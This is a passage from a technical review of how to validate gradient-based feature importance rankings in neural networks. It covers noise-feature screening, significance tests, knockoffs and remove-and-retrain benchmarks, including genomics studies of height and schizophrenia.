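The group score assumes the features in the group move together. Caraker and colleagues suggest grouping features with correlations above 0.5, reporting the group's total importance and telling readers that the order within the group is unstable. But a correlation of 0.5 means one feature accounts for only a quarter of the other's variance. Used alone, the rule would also have grouped age and credit history in the loan data, where the order was clear. It is better to use correlation to find candidate groups and then check whether retraining changes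 the order within them.

Sometimes the groups are known in advance, such as when features come from different instruments. Jenul, Schrunner and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking Feature-Block Importance in Artificial Multiblock Neural Networks*, compared several ways of ranking such groups, or blocks. One calculates a gradient-based score for every feature and takes the sum, mean or maximum over the block. The sum favours large blocks, and the maximum ignores all but the highest-scoring feature. Another method replaces the block's internal signals with their averages and measures how much the output changes. This can detect information that the features carry only in combination.

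One study tested the methods on artificial data with 256 correlated features in eight blocks. It trained 30 networks for each version of the task and removed those that predicted poorly, leaving 18 to 20 per version, so the results apply only to networks that had learned the task well. Two blocks counted as tied if their scores did not differ significantly across the networks. In the version where the blocks had the same number of important features but with different strengths, every method found the intended order.

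Ties need a test of this kind, because averaging never produces one by itself. Two interchangeable features still get slightly different averages, and a new set of networks would reverse them half the time. Caraker and colleagues calculate

Z = |average difference| / (s/√M)

where s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two scores across M networks, and treat a pair as tied if Z is below 1.96. They suggest starting with five models. With so few, the threshold should be 2.78, because 1.96 would declare a false order for about 12 percent of tied pairs instead of 5 percent.

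A pair that passes the test has a reliable order on average, but not necessarily in any one network. With 25 networks and a Z of 2, the gap is about 0.4 standard deviations, so a single network has a 34 percent chance of reversing the order. Caraker and colleagues give a flip rate of about 2.5 percent or less for pairs that pass, which conflicts with their formula.

With many features, ties can also be inconsistent. Feature A may tie with B, and B with C, while A ranks clearly above C. Neuhof and Benjamini's rank intervals handle this if the analyst uses one row per network instead of one row per sample. Features with overlapping intervals need not form a single tied group.

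## How can a real score be told from a useless feature's?

Two features can keep the same order after retraining even if neither carries any information about the outcome. An analyst therefore also needs to know how high a useless feature would score. Its score is almost never zero, because a trained network has small gradients even for a useless feature, and taking absolute values stops the positive and negative ones from cancelling.

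### The noise floor

If a useless feature's gradients are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation s, their signed average tends to zero, but their average absolute value is

E|g| = s√(2/π) ≈ 0.8s

Averaging over more samples measures this floor more precisely but doesn't lower it.

The size of s depends mainly on the training. The simplest case is a linear regression on n training samples with d independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the outcome contains noise with standard deviation σ, the weight of a useless feature has a standard error of about σ/√(n − d), so the feature scores about 0.8σ/√(n − d).

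| Training samples | Features | Typical score of a useless feature (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 90 | 0.25 |

The model in the last row overfits. It has almost as many weights as samples and uses them to fit the noise. A flexible network can overfit even with few features. If two samples differ only by 0.1 in a useless feature, and measurement error makes their outcomes differ by 1, a network that fits both exactly has an average slope of 10 between them.

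A ranking has a top feature whether or not any feature is useful. In a linear model whose 100 features are all useless, the top one typically scores 2.7s, more than three times the average, so it would look clearly useful.

No fixed threshold works for every problem. In a task where the class depended on whether two features had the same sign, Steppe found that those two features scored about 2.1 and five noise features scored between 0.13 and 0.15. In data on armour-piercing projectiles, noise and the projectile's mass both scored about 0.15. In the sensor-image problem, two noise features scored 0.09 and 0.12.

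### Screening with a noise feature

Lisa Belue and Kenneth Bauer proposed adding a feature made of random numbers to measure the score a useless feature gets. Sumrell's *An Investigation of Preliminary Feature Screening Using Signal-to-Noise Ratios* (1996) lists the steps of their procedure.

1. Add a noise feature to the data.
2. Train the network.
3. Compute the score of every feature, including the noise feature.
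4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 30 times, with new starting weights and a new random split into training and test data.
5. Assume that the noise feature's average score is normally distributed, and compute the upper end of a one-sided confidence interval for its mean.
6. Keep the features whose average score lies above that bound.
7. Retrain the network with only these features.

With 30 networks and a confidence level of 95 percent, the bound is the noise feature's mean score plus 1.70 standard errors. The noise feature has to be on the same scale as the others. Random numbers between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of 0.29, so without standardisation their gradients would be about 3.5 times too large.

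In Steppe's figures for the two-feature task, the noise feature had a mean of 0.141 and a standard error of 0.012, so the rule gives a bound of 0.162. Both real features pass, and the four other noise features fail. In the sensor-image problem, the bound is 0.106, and the second noise feature passes with 0.115. Because the rule allows for uncertainty in the noise feature's mean but not in the other feature's, a useless feature with the same true mean and spread as the noise passes about 12 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

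Steppe corrected this with a paired t-test on the difference between each feature's score and the noise score in the same network. A Bonferroni correction makes the test stricter by dividing the allowed error rate by the number of features. In the sensor-image problem, the second noise feature had a test statistic of 1.62, below the threshold of 2.76.

The paired test can still mislead when the networks are all retrained on one dataset. In any finite dataset, a useless feature and the noise feature both correlate slightly with the outcome by chance, and every network is trained on the same chance correlations. More retraining shrinks the standard errors until the test only detects which of these correlations is larger, so a useless feature passes about half the time.

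It is safer to draw new random numbers for each network and compare a feature with the highest noise scores rather than their mean. A useless feature that is independent of the others has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring higher than all 19 noise features of the same kind. Genomics benchmarks use decoy variants in a similar way.

A feature can score higher than noise without being useful. In the sensor-image problem, all nine real features outscored the noise feature, but removing the two lowest-scoring ones hardly changed the network's accuracy. Steppe attributes this partly to correlations among the features.

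### Signal-to-noise screening

Training 30 networks was expensive in the 1990s, so Bauer and colleagues looked for a method that needed only one. Bauer, Stephen Alsing and Kelly Greene published it in 2000, and Sumrell's thesis, which Bauer supervised, describes an early version. It compares the first-layer weights of feature j with those of the noise feature N:

SN_j = 10 log₁₀ (Σ_h w_jh² / Σ_h w_Nh²)

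The score is in decibels, so a feature with the same sum of squared weights as the noise feature scores 0, and one with ten times that sum scores 10. Once the scores have settled, the analyst pauses training, removes the lowest-scoring feature and resumes, repeating this until none of the original features is left. The analyst then keeps the first feature whose removal clearly raised the test error and all those removed after it.

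Sumrell tested the score on measurements of iris flowers, adding a shuffled copy of each of the four real features. In ten runs of one network design, petal length and width scored between 7.6 and 18.3 decibels, while the shuffled copies scored between −10.8 and 9.1. A score of 9.1 means that a useless copy had eight times the noise feature's sum of squared weights, which could happen because the noise feature's own weights varied from run to run. Shuffled sepal width also passed a paired test against the noise feature in several of the 27 network designs.

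Removing features step by step gives some protection against such errors, since the final decision depends on the test error. Sumrell recommends the method as a rough first screening before one of the slower procedures. Like other weight-based scores, it measures how strongly a feature enters the network but leaves out the effect of the later layers, which the gradient includes.

### A significance test for averaged squared gradients

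Horel and Giesecke (2019), in *Significance Tests for Neural Networks*, derive the noise floor mathematically. They assume that the outcome is Y = f₀(X) + ε, where f₀ is the unknown true function and ε is noise. The null hypothesis is that f₀ has no slope in feature j anywhere in the data:

H₀: λ_j = E[(∂f₀/∂x_j)²] = 0

The test statistic, λ̂_j, is the mean squared gradient of the trained network f_n over the n samples. Squaring, unlike taking the absolute value, makes the statistic differentiable, as the proof requires.

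Under the null hypothesis, any slope in feature j comes from the network's estimation error, f_n − f₀. Horel and Giesecke prove that this error, multiplied by a growing factor r_n, approaches a random function h* as the number of samples n increases. Therefore

r_n² λ̂_j → E[(∂h*/∂x_j)²], where r_n = (n/log n)^((d+1)/(4d+2))

Under mild further conditions, the statistic's limiting distribution is a mixture of chi-squared distributions, which describe sums of squared normal variables. The analyst rejects the null hypothesis at the 5 percent level if the statistic exceeds the 95th percentile of this limiting distribution.

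The formula implies that the floor falls slowly as the number of samples, n, grows. With eight features, n/log n must be about 14 times as large to halve the root mean square gradient of a useless feature. In a linear regression with many more samples than features, four times as many samples are enough.

The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The samples are independent, and the features have a positive density throughout a box. This excludes flags, gaps and exact copies.
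- The network has one hidden layer of sigmoid units and minimises squared error. The number of units grows with n, but not too fast.
- Training comes close to the best fit such a network can achieve.
- The true function is smooth, and a constant B limits the size of its derivatives.

The threshold depends on B, which nobody knows in practice. In one version of the test, Horel and Giesecke estimate B by adding noise features and taking the largest statistic among them.

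They tested the method on 250 artificial datasets of 100,000 samples each, using the equation

Y = 8 + X1² + X2·X3 + cos(X4) + exp(X5·X6) + 0.1·X7 + ε

An eighth feature, X8, had no effect. The test found all seven real features in every dataset, whereas an ordinary linear regression reliably found only X7. The result for X8 depended on the method used to compute the limiting distribution. Cutting off an infinite series after a few terms produced false positives in 35 percent of the datasets, when the intended rate was 5 percent. An approximation based on 500 random networks produced no false positives.

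A well-calibrated 5 percent test would have given about 12 false positives in 250 datasets, so the threshold behind the second result, which Horel and Giesecke call perfect, may have been too high. Such a threshold could miss weak features, but this experiment couldn't show that, because even the weakest real feature, X7, had a statistic of 0.01, about 2,400 times that of X8. When Horel and Giesecke made some features correlated, with correlations of up to 0.5 before a final transformation, the false positive rate was 0.4 percent.

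With real data, the test may rule out few features. On 76,247 California house sales, it found only four of 68 features insignificant. With samples this large, significance mostly means that an effect isn't exactly zero. *A Sieve Quasi-likelihood Ratio Test for Neural Networks* (2022) tests the same null hypothesis with a statistic that follows an ordinary chi-squared distribution in large samples, again for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units.

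### Knockoff features

A noise feature is a poor control for a useless feature that correlates with a useful one. Suppose that x₁ affects the outcome and x₂ does not, but the two have a correlation of 0.9. In a linear regression, this correlation multiplies the standard error of x₂'s weight by 1/√(1 − 0.9²), or about 2.3. Shuffling x₂ gives a copy with the same distribution but no correlation with x₁, so the original x₂ scores on average about 2.3 times as high as the copy, although both are useless.

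Knockoffs are artificial features that keep these correlations. *DeepPINK* (Lu, Fan and colleagues, 2018) defines them by two conditions. Swapping any set of features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all features and knockoffs unchanged, and the knockoffs must carry no information about the outcome beyond what the real features carry. In the example, the knockoff of x₂ also has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁.

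The procedure has four steps.

1. Generate a knockoff for each of the d features without using the outcome.
2. Train a network on all 2d inputs.
3. Compute W_j, the score of feature j minus the score of its knockoff.
4. Find the smallest threshold t for which (1 + number of W_j ≤ −t) / (number of W_j ≥ t) is at most q, and keep the features with W_j ≥ t.

The W_j of a useless feature is equally likely to be positive or negative, because the feature and its knockoff are interchangeable. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many useless features have large positive ones. If the knockoffs are valid, the expected share of useless features among those kept, called the false discovery rate, is at most q. Because of the 1 in the formula, the procedure must keep at least 1/q features or none. With q at 10 percent, it keeps at least ten if it keeps any.

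The average absolute gradient is a valid score for this purpose. *Novel Knockoff Generation and Importance Measures with Heterogeneous Data via Conditional Residuals* (Mason and Fei, 2025) uses it under the name "mean absolute local derivative", and *DiffKnock* (2025) uses gradients of the loss. But as *SelectPFN* (2026) points out, the choice of score determines the method's power (the share of real features it finds).

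Knockoff tests can have very low power. Lu and colleagues simulated 1,000 samples with 200 features, ten of which affected the outcome through a cubic function. An ordinary network trained on features and knockoffs, with scores based on its weights, found none of the ten. DeepPINK found all of them, and only 4 percent of the features it selected had no effect on the outcome. DeepPINK first sends each feature and its knockoff into a shared unit through two weights that start out equal, so the two compete directly during training.

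*GRIP2* (Zou and Tian, 2026) compares several scores on data about mutations that make HIV resistant to drugs. The paper's method averages the size of each feature's first-layer weights over many penalty settings during a single training run. The table shows averages over seven drugs, with an allowed false discovery rate of 5 percent.

| Score | Share of known mutations found | False discovery rate |
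|---|---|---|
| GRIP2 | 22.2% | 4.3% |
| Linear model | 19.1% | 3.7% |
| Shapley attribution | 7.0% | 2.9% |
| Average absolute gradient | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| DeepPINK | 0% | 0% |

The average absolute gradient produced few false discoveries because it produced hardly any discoveries. This was a hard test for it because the data suit a linear model. Each feature marks whether a mutation is present, and resistance is roughly a sum of separate effects. DeepPINK had done much better on HIV data in its own paper, where the allowed false discovery rate was 20 percent and the knockoffs were of a different type.

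Strong correlations reduce power for any score. If two normally distributed features have a correlation of 0.9 and their knockoffs are equally good, each feature has a correlation of at least 0.8 with its own knockoff. The network can then easily divide a real effect between a feature and its knockoff. Knockoffs also require a good model of how the features are distributed. On smartphone sensor data with approximate knockoffs, Zou and Tian found that DeepPINK and the linear method often exceeded the allowed rate of false discoveries.

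*Provable FDR Control for Deep Feature Selection* (Sawaya, 2025) uses signed gradients instead of knockoffs. The method splits the data in half, trains a network on each half and adds up each feature's gradients in each network without taking absolute values. The two sums have the same sign half the time for a useless feature and should usually have the same sign for a real one. The analyst gives each feature a positive score if the signs agree and a negative score if they don't, then counts large negative scores as in the knockoff procedure.

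With 500 independent features and 2,000 samples, a standard network found 83 percent of the real features at a false discovery rate of 7.5 percent. With 500 samples, it found only 3 percent. The theory does not cover many kinds of correlation between features. Signed sums also miss symmetric effects, such as the effect of b in the power-plant model, which the average absolute gradient captures well.

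### RATE

RATE, short for relative centrality, uses uncertainty about the model instead of an added feature. Ish-Horowicz, Udwin and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks Through Variable Importance*, apply it to networks whose last-layer weights have a probability distribution instead of fixed values. Each draw of these weights gives a different set of predictions f. The effect size of feature j is its covariance with those predictions:

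β_j = cov(x_j, f)

Over many draws, the effect sizes form a joint distribution. RATE measures how much the distribution of the other features' effect sizes changes if β_j is set to zero. It measures this change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. RATE then divides each feature's divergence by the total over all features, so the scores add up to 1.

RATE finds features associated with the predictions, including some that the network doesn't use, because its effect sizes are based on covariances rather than gradients. If the network computes f = x₁, and x₂ has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁, the gradient for x₂ is zero but its effect size is 90 percent of that of x₁ (for standardised features). In the power-plant model, by contrast, b has a covariance of zero with b², although b's average absolute gradient is 3.

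Because the scores add up to 1, at least one of the d features always scores 1/d or more, even if all are useless. RATE accounts for uncertainty in the last layer but still needs a comparison with noise. *Full Bayesian Significance Testing for Neural Networks* (2024) keeps the gradient and tests it over a distribution of models. The test can use Horel and Giesecke's average for a whole dataset or the gradient at a single sample.

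### Randomising the weights

Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a different check in 2018. The analyst computes an explanation for a trained network, replaces the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and computes the explanation again. If the explanation hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the network learned. In their tests on image classifiers, plain gradient maps changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, changed very little.

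For an averaged ranking, the check can reveal when the order comes from how the data was prepared. Random first-layer weights usually have the same spread for every feature, so all features get similar gradients. If the analyst feeds in unstandardised features and multiplies each score by the feature's standard deviation, the randomised network ranks features by standard deviation. Income with a standard deviation of 30,000 dollars would score about 2,000 times as high as age with a standard deviation of 15 years. If the trained network gives a similar order, that order may come from the features' units.

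Passing the check is weak evidence for a ranking. A network that has memorised measurement error also has different gradients from a random one, so the check can't distinguish a real feature from a useless one. With only ten features, the rank correlation between two unrelated orders has a standard deviation of 0.33, so a single randomised network is not enough. Zou and Tian cite Adebayo and colleagues for the claim that scores vary between equally accurate models, but a network with random weights isn't accurate.

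Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argued in 2021 that some of the original conclusions had more to do with the image tasks used in the tests than with the explanation methods. In 2023, Alexander Binder and colleagues showed that noisy, uninformative maps easily do well on the check. They also showed that strongly active units tend to keep a large effect on the output after the layers above them are randomised, so even a good explanation may change only partly.

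Adebayo and colleagues' second check is more useful here. It retrains the network on shuffled outcomes, so that no feature carries any information. Repeating this many times gives a noise floor for each feature and preserves the correlations between features. But the floor can be too high, because shuffling turns all of the outcome's variance into noise. If the features explain 90 percent of the variance, the standard deviation of the noise in a linear regression becomes 3.2 times as large, and so does the floor.

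### A worked verdict

An analyst has five standardised features and trains 99 networks, adding a new noise feature each time. The noise scores have a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.04, and the highest is 0.20. For the last column, the analyst counts the noise scores at or above each feature's average score, adds 1 and divides by 100. The result is roughly the chance that a useless feature, independent of the others, would score at least that high.

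| Feature | Average score | Noise scores at least as high | Chance if useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 of 99 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.35 | 0 of 99 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.16 | 7 of 99 | 0.08 |
| D | 0.12 | 30 of 99 | 0.31 |
| E | 0.09 | 59 of 99 | 0.60 |

Belue and Bauer's bound would be 0.107, so their rule would keep A, B, C and D. But almost a third of the noise features scored at least as high as D. The Bonferroni limit for five features and a total error rate of 5 percent is 0.01 per feature, and only A and B meet it.

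If B has a correlation of 0.9 with A, its floor is about 2.3 times as high as an independent feature's, so its score of 0.35 is comparable to a score of 0.15 for an independent feature. About one noise feature in ten scored at least 0.15. The knockoff procedure can't help here, because with only five features it can't keep any at an allowed false discovery rate of 10 percent. The analyst could replace B in each network with a random substitute that has the same correlation with A, and compare B's score with the substitutes' scores.

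A is therefore clearly above the floor, and B is too, unless it correlates strongly with A. C might be a weak real feature. More training data would lower the floor and help decide whether it is. The scores of D and E give no evidence that either is useful, so their order means nothing.

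## How well does the ranking do in tests against other methods?

A feature can score well above the noise floor and still rank too high or too low among the real features. To test whether another method ranks them better, researchers need to know the features' importance in advance or have some other way to grade a ranking. In an early comparison in 1999, Philippe Leray and Patrick Gallinari grouped methods for choosing a network's inputs by whether they used only the weights, first derivatives or second derivatives, and ran representative methods on the same test problems. Those problems had few inputs by today's standards, while a recent test in genetics has more than half a million.

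### Planted variants in a model of height

Reynolds and Pan (2025), in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, compared the average absolute gradient with three other methods, using networks that predict people's height from their DNA. The data came from about 300,000 participants in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. After removing the effects of age and sex on height, Reynolds and Pan trained networks with three hidden layers on 80 percent of the participants. For every method, they scored each genetic variant by its average absolute attribution over about 33,000 other participants.

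The three other methods were integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP. DeepLIFT traces the difference between a sample and a baseline through the network layer by layer. Gradient SHAP approximates Shapley attributions by multiplying gradients by the difference between the sample and a baseline. The baseline for all three was an imaginary person with the most common genotype at every position.

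There were three tests:

- **Recall.** They planted 400 artificial variants with a known relationship to height, 100 of each of four types. For an additive variant, each copy of the rarer version of the DNA has the same effect. For a dominant one, a single copy has the full effect, and for a recessive one, only two copies have any. Interacting variants come in pairs and matter only in combination. Recall is the share of planted variants that a method ranks in the top 1 percent, which has 5,530 places.
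- **Precision.** They gave every real variant a decoy, made by shuffling genotypes among the participants. If useless real variants reach the top as often as decoys do, the precision is 1 minus the number of decoys at the top divided by the number of real variants there.
- **Stability.** They trained ten networks with different random starts and divided the standard deviation of each variant's score by its mean. The table gives the median of this relative spread over all variants.

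| Measure | Plain gradients | Plain, smoothed | Integrated gradients | Integrated, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive variants recovered | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dominant variants recovered | 99% | 99% | 39% | 99% |
| Recessive variants recovered | 15% | 16% | 1% | 24% |
| Interacting variants recovered | 20% | 20% | 20% | 21% |
| Precision | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Relative spread | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
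| Combined score | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.64 |

DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP had almost exactly the same results as integrated gradients. Smoothing here means SmoothGrad, which averages the attributions of several copies of a sample, each with different random noise added.

Plain gradients recovered 234 of the 400 planted variants, and integrated gradients recovered 160. A standard genetic association study tests each variant separately with linear regression. It recovered 183, none of them recessive or interacting. A random ranking would recover about four. The precision figures imply that the top 1 percent of the combined list contained about 900 decoys when ranked by plain gradients and about 2,200 when ranked by integrated gradients.

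The relative spread is harder to interpret because most of the half a million variants have little effect on height. The median therefore describes variants with scores close to noise better than it describes the top-ranked ones. Suppose scores are independent and roughly normal, and one variant's average score is 50 percent higher than another's. A single network would then reverse their order 23 percent of the time with a spread of 0.38, and 27 percent with a spread of 0.46. Plain gradients are more stable by this measure, but the difference is small.

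The legend of supplementary Table S3 conflicts with this result. It describes plain gradients as the most variable method, at about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ against 0.4 to 0.5 × 10⁻⁴ for the others. According to the main text, the same table shows that plain gradients are the most stable in networks with two and four hidden layers. The legend may describe standard deviations before division by the mean, which would be larger for plain gradients simply because their scores are larger. Until Reynolds and Pan correct either the legend or the main text, the stability result is less certain than the other two results.

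The combined score is the geometric mean of recall, precision and a stability score. Plain gradients come first, but they lead the smoothed methods by only 0.02, and the smoothed methods recovered slightly more planted variants (244). Plain gradients also lead when the top 10 percent is used instead of the top 1 percent, scoring 0.58 against 0.55 for smoothed integrated gradients and 0.50 for the unsmoothed version. In the top 10 percent, integrated gradients recover more of the interacting variants than plain gradients do, 34 percent against 28 percent. All the recall figures come from a single network, so retraining could reverse gaps of a few variants.

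### Why plain gradients came first

Reynolds and Pan don't explain why the simplest method did best. The most likely reason, inferred from their design, is that the other methods multiply each gradient by how far the participant's genotype is from the most common one. For a rare variant, most people have the most common genotype, so this distance is zero and they add nothing to the score. If 6 percent of all copies are the rarer version, the average distance is only 0.12.

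Some of their results fit this explanation. The rivals' scores were nearly identical, as they would be if the network were close to linear and each method multiplied the slope by the departure. Integrated gradients did much worse on the dominant variants than on the additive ones. The design required 10 to 14 percent of people to carry each dominant variant, so these variants were rare, at frequencies of about 5 to 7 percent, while the additive ones could reach 20 percent.

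Third, smoothing raised integrated gradients' recall of dominant variants from 39 to 99 percent but hardly changed that of plain gradients. Reynolds and Pan attribute the improvement to less noisy gradients, but less noise should have helped plain gradients too. Adding noise to the genotypes also moves everyone away from the baseline, including people with the most common genotype. With a limited number of noisy copies, these shifts don't quite average out to zero, so everyone contributes to the score in proportion to the slope, as with plain gradients.

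If this is right, the test favoured plain gradients, because the planted variants had frequencies between 5 and 20 percent and many real variants are more common. The table below compares two variants in a linear model of height. Each has a correlation of 0.03 with height, which has a standard deviation of 1.

| | Frequency 6% | Frequency 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Slope per copy (plain gradient) | 0.089 | 0.046 |
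| Average departure from the commonest genotype | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.011 | 0.028 |
| Slope × standard deviation | 0.030 | 0.030 |

Both variants account for the same share of the variation in height. Plain gradients rank the rare variant first, because it must have a steeper slope to reach the same correlation, while integrated gradients rank the common one first. Only the slope multiplied by the standard deviation ranks them equally, and Reynolds and Pan did not test that version.

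Rarity alone can't explain the difference in precision, since each decoy is as common as the real variant it copies. But the departure could still affect precision, because the random part of a slope, left over from the starting weights, is about the same size for every variant. Plain gradients therefore give all decoys a similar noise level, while integrated gradients give a decoy with a frequency of 30 percent five times as much noise as a decoy with a frequency of 6 percent. Common decoys can then outrank rare variants with real effects.

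A simple check would be to multiply each variant's average absolute gradient by its average departure and rank the variants again. If the recall of dominant variants fell to about 39 percent, the multiplication would be the cause.

The planted variants were also easier to find than real ones. Reynolds and Pan generated them from the participants' heights, independently of neighbouring DNA, whereas real variants correlate with their neighbours. A network can divide a real effect among several correlated variants, which lowers the score of each. The decoys don't correlate with real variants either, so a real variant with no effect of its own can score higher than the decoys because it lies next to one that has an effect. It then counts towards the precision.

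### A genetic test with the opposite result

Yelmen and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in their 2026 study of schizophrenia. They kept the real genotypes of their 9,139 participants and simulated who had the disease, using either 100 or 1,000 causal variants and three levels of noise. In each of the six scenarios, they trained ten networks and compared plain gradients, integrated gradients and permutation importance. They counted a detected signal as correct if it lay within 100,000 DNA letters of a causal variant.

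With the strict threshold, integrated gradients produced the fewest false positives across the simulations. They also did fairly well with a looser threshold when the noise was low or moderate. Yelmen and colleagues therefore used only integrated gradients to search for loci in the real schizophrenia data. Integrated gradients had better precision than logistic regression in most settings but generally found fewer true signals.

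The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they used different baselines. Yelmen and colleagues used a baseline of zero, which in their coding of −1, 0 and 1 stands for one copy of each version. People with two copies of the common version therefore differ from the baseline by 1 instead of 0. The average difference from the baseline is 0.89 for a variant with a frequency of 6 percent and 0.58 for one with a frequency of 30 percent. This baseline slightly favours rare variants, whereas the one in the height study strongly favoured common ones.

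Integrated gradients also had the advantage of a baseline chosen for its results in preliminary runs, while plain gradients have no baseline to adjust. That baseline, zero, matches the simulation, in which an interaction has no effect if either variant is coded 0. A fairer comparison would choose the baseline on one set of simulated diseases and test it on another whose effects don't vanish at the baseline.

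Half of the causal variants in the simulation were meant to be dominant or recessive, but the printed formulas for both types give the full effect to people coded 1 and none to people coded 0 or −1, which is a recessive effect. If the simulation followed these formulas, half of the causal variants were recessive, the type that all methods detected poorly in the height study. This could explain why every method except one linear tool detected mainly interacting variants.

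Other differences between the studies could matter too. The height study had over 30 times as many participants, predicted a continuous trait, and took its ranking from a single network, while Yelmen and colleagues rescaled each patient's scores and combined ten networks. Neither study can show which method is better for genetics in general, so researchers with a new application need to test the methods on their own planted variants, with frequencies like those of the variants they are looking for.

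### Removing features and retraining

Researchers often can't add features whose importance they know in advance, so they test a ranking by deleting the top features and measuring how much accuracy the network loses. But the network may lose accuracy simply because it was never trained on images with most of their pixels missing. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) addressed this problem in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* with a test called remove-and-retrain, which trains a new network on the altered data.

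1. Train an image classifier and score every pixel in every image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on test images altered in the same way. A larger loss means a better ranking.

Retraining makes a large difference to measured accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the original network was 76.68 percent accurate. When Hooker and colleagues removed a random 90 percent of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5 percent, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.53 percent. The remaining pixels still held most of the information, but the original network couldn't use it.

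One study tested 18 scoring methods on three image datasets and trained five networks for each setting. Removing the pixels with the highest gradients reduced accuracy less than removing random pixels, at every level of removal and on all three datasets. The same was true of integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. An edge filter that ignores the network did at least as well as these methods.

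This result is often cited as evidence against gradients, but the formula in the paper keeps the sign of the gradient, so pixels with large negative gradients rank last. Squaring the scores ranks the pixels of an image in the same order as taking absolute values. With squared scores, all three methods did slightly better than random removal. Averaging squared gradients over 15 noisy copies of each image did far better, while averaging signed gradients over the copies did worse than a single gradient.

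Later studies found problems with the test itself. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as clues. If the pixels with the highest gradients trace a bird's outline, deleting them leaves a bird-shaped hole, which the retrained network can learn to recognise. Random deletion leaves no such clue, which may be why it did more damage.

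The test also favours smooth maps, because a network can guess a single missing pixel from its neighbours but not a whole missing region. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), which used small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, removing pixels in the order ranked by integrated gradients did not lower accuracy until 70 percent were gone. Methods with smoother maps did better, and smoothing the maps from one of the paper's own methods improved its result. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also found a persistent bias towards blurry maps.

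Using one ranking for a whole table largely avoids these two problems, but a third remains. The analyst deletes the same columns from every sample, so the gaps give no information about any particular sample, and there is no map to blur.

### What retraining measures

Retraining tests whether the data still contain enough information to predict the outcome. It doesn't directly test which features the original network relied on. In the duplicated temperature example, if the network uses only x₁, the gradient ranking correctly puts x₁ first. But if the analyst deletes x₁ and retrains, the new network uses the copy, x₂, and loses no accuracy, so the correct ranking gets the lowest possible score.

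Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until the last of several redundant features is removed, and they suggest removing features in stages and looking for sudden drops. They also acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one under study. *GANMEX* (2020) draws the same distinction and describes the retraining test as more an indicator of a dataset's key features. In Hooker and colleagues' artificial example, which had 4 informative features out of 16, retraining correctly exposed the worst possible ranking, since accuracy stayed constant until the 12 useless features were gone. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly and the ranking looked good.

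Bontonou, Haget and colleagues (2024) give an extreme example of redundancy in *A comparative analysis of gene expression profiling*. They trained classifiers to distinguish breast tumours from healthy tissue by the activity of 14,373 genes and ranked the genes by integrated gradients. For most of the models, retraining on the top ten genes was enough to reach the best accuracy, but so was retraining on the 100 lowest-ranked genes. About 90 percent of the genes differed significantly between tumours and healthy tissue, so almost any sufficiently large set would be enough.

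Without retraining, by contrast, masking just a small share of the top genes disrupted the predictions of one type of logistic regression, which means that the model did rely on those genes. A neural network on the same data was much less affected.

Bontonou and colleagues also found that a network performed better when they retrained it on genes chosen by other methods than on the genes its own ranking put first. One of these methods, DESeq2, compares gene activity between groups without using the network, so it can't show what the network relies on. It would still score higher than the network's own ranking in a test based on retraining. Such a test is useful for choosing which genes to measure in future, but it is a poor way to check whether a ranking describes a particular network.

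### Remove-and-retrain on tables

*AGOP-IxG*, published in May 2026, applied the test to tabular data. Its method multiplies each sample's gradient by a shortened version of the average gradient outer product, and then by the sample's difference from the mean. The benchmark compares this method with integrated gradients, Shapley attributions, LIME and gradient × input (each gradient multiplied by the feature's value), but not with plain gradients.

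The study used two datasets, one for predicting the incomes of 45,222 people and one for predicting which of 30,000 credit card customers will default. For each method, it averaged the attributions to rank the features, replaced the top 5 to 50 percent of features with their means, and retrained the model. The score is the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of features removed, so lower is better. Doubling the score gives the average accuracy over the range.

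| Method | Income | Credit default |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.394 | 0.381 |
| Gradient × input | 0.394 | 0.383 |
| LIME | 0.395 | 0.374 |
| Shapley attributions | 0.397 | 0.376 |
| AGOP-IxG | 0.401 | 0.379 |

The methods differ by less than 0.01 on both datasets. The new method came last on income and third on credit default, while gradient × input was almost tied for first on one dataset and last on the other. The paper concludes that all five methods find comparably important features.

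That conclusion is stronger than the data support, because accuracy could vary only within a narrow range in these tests. About 75 percent of the people in the income data are in the lower income group, so a model that ignored every feature could reach that accuracy. The full model reached 81.5 percent. On this scale, the gap of 0.0065 between the best and worst methods is about a fifth of the possible range, and it is also large compared with the variation between seeds.

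The credit data are less informative still. About 78 percent of the customers did not default, so always predicting "no default" would be slightly more accurate than the full model, which is 77.4 percent accurate. Deleting important features can't do much harm to such a model. The benchmark also doesn't include a random ranking, so it can't show whether any of the five methods beats chance.

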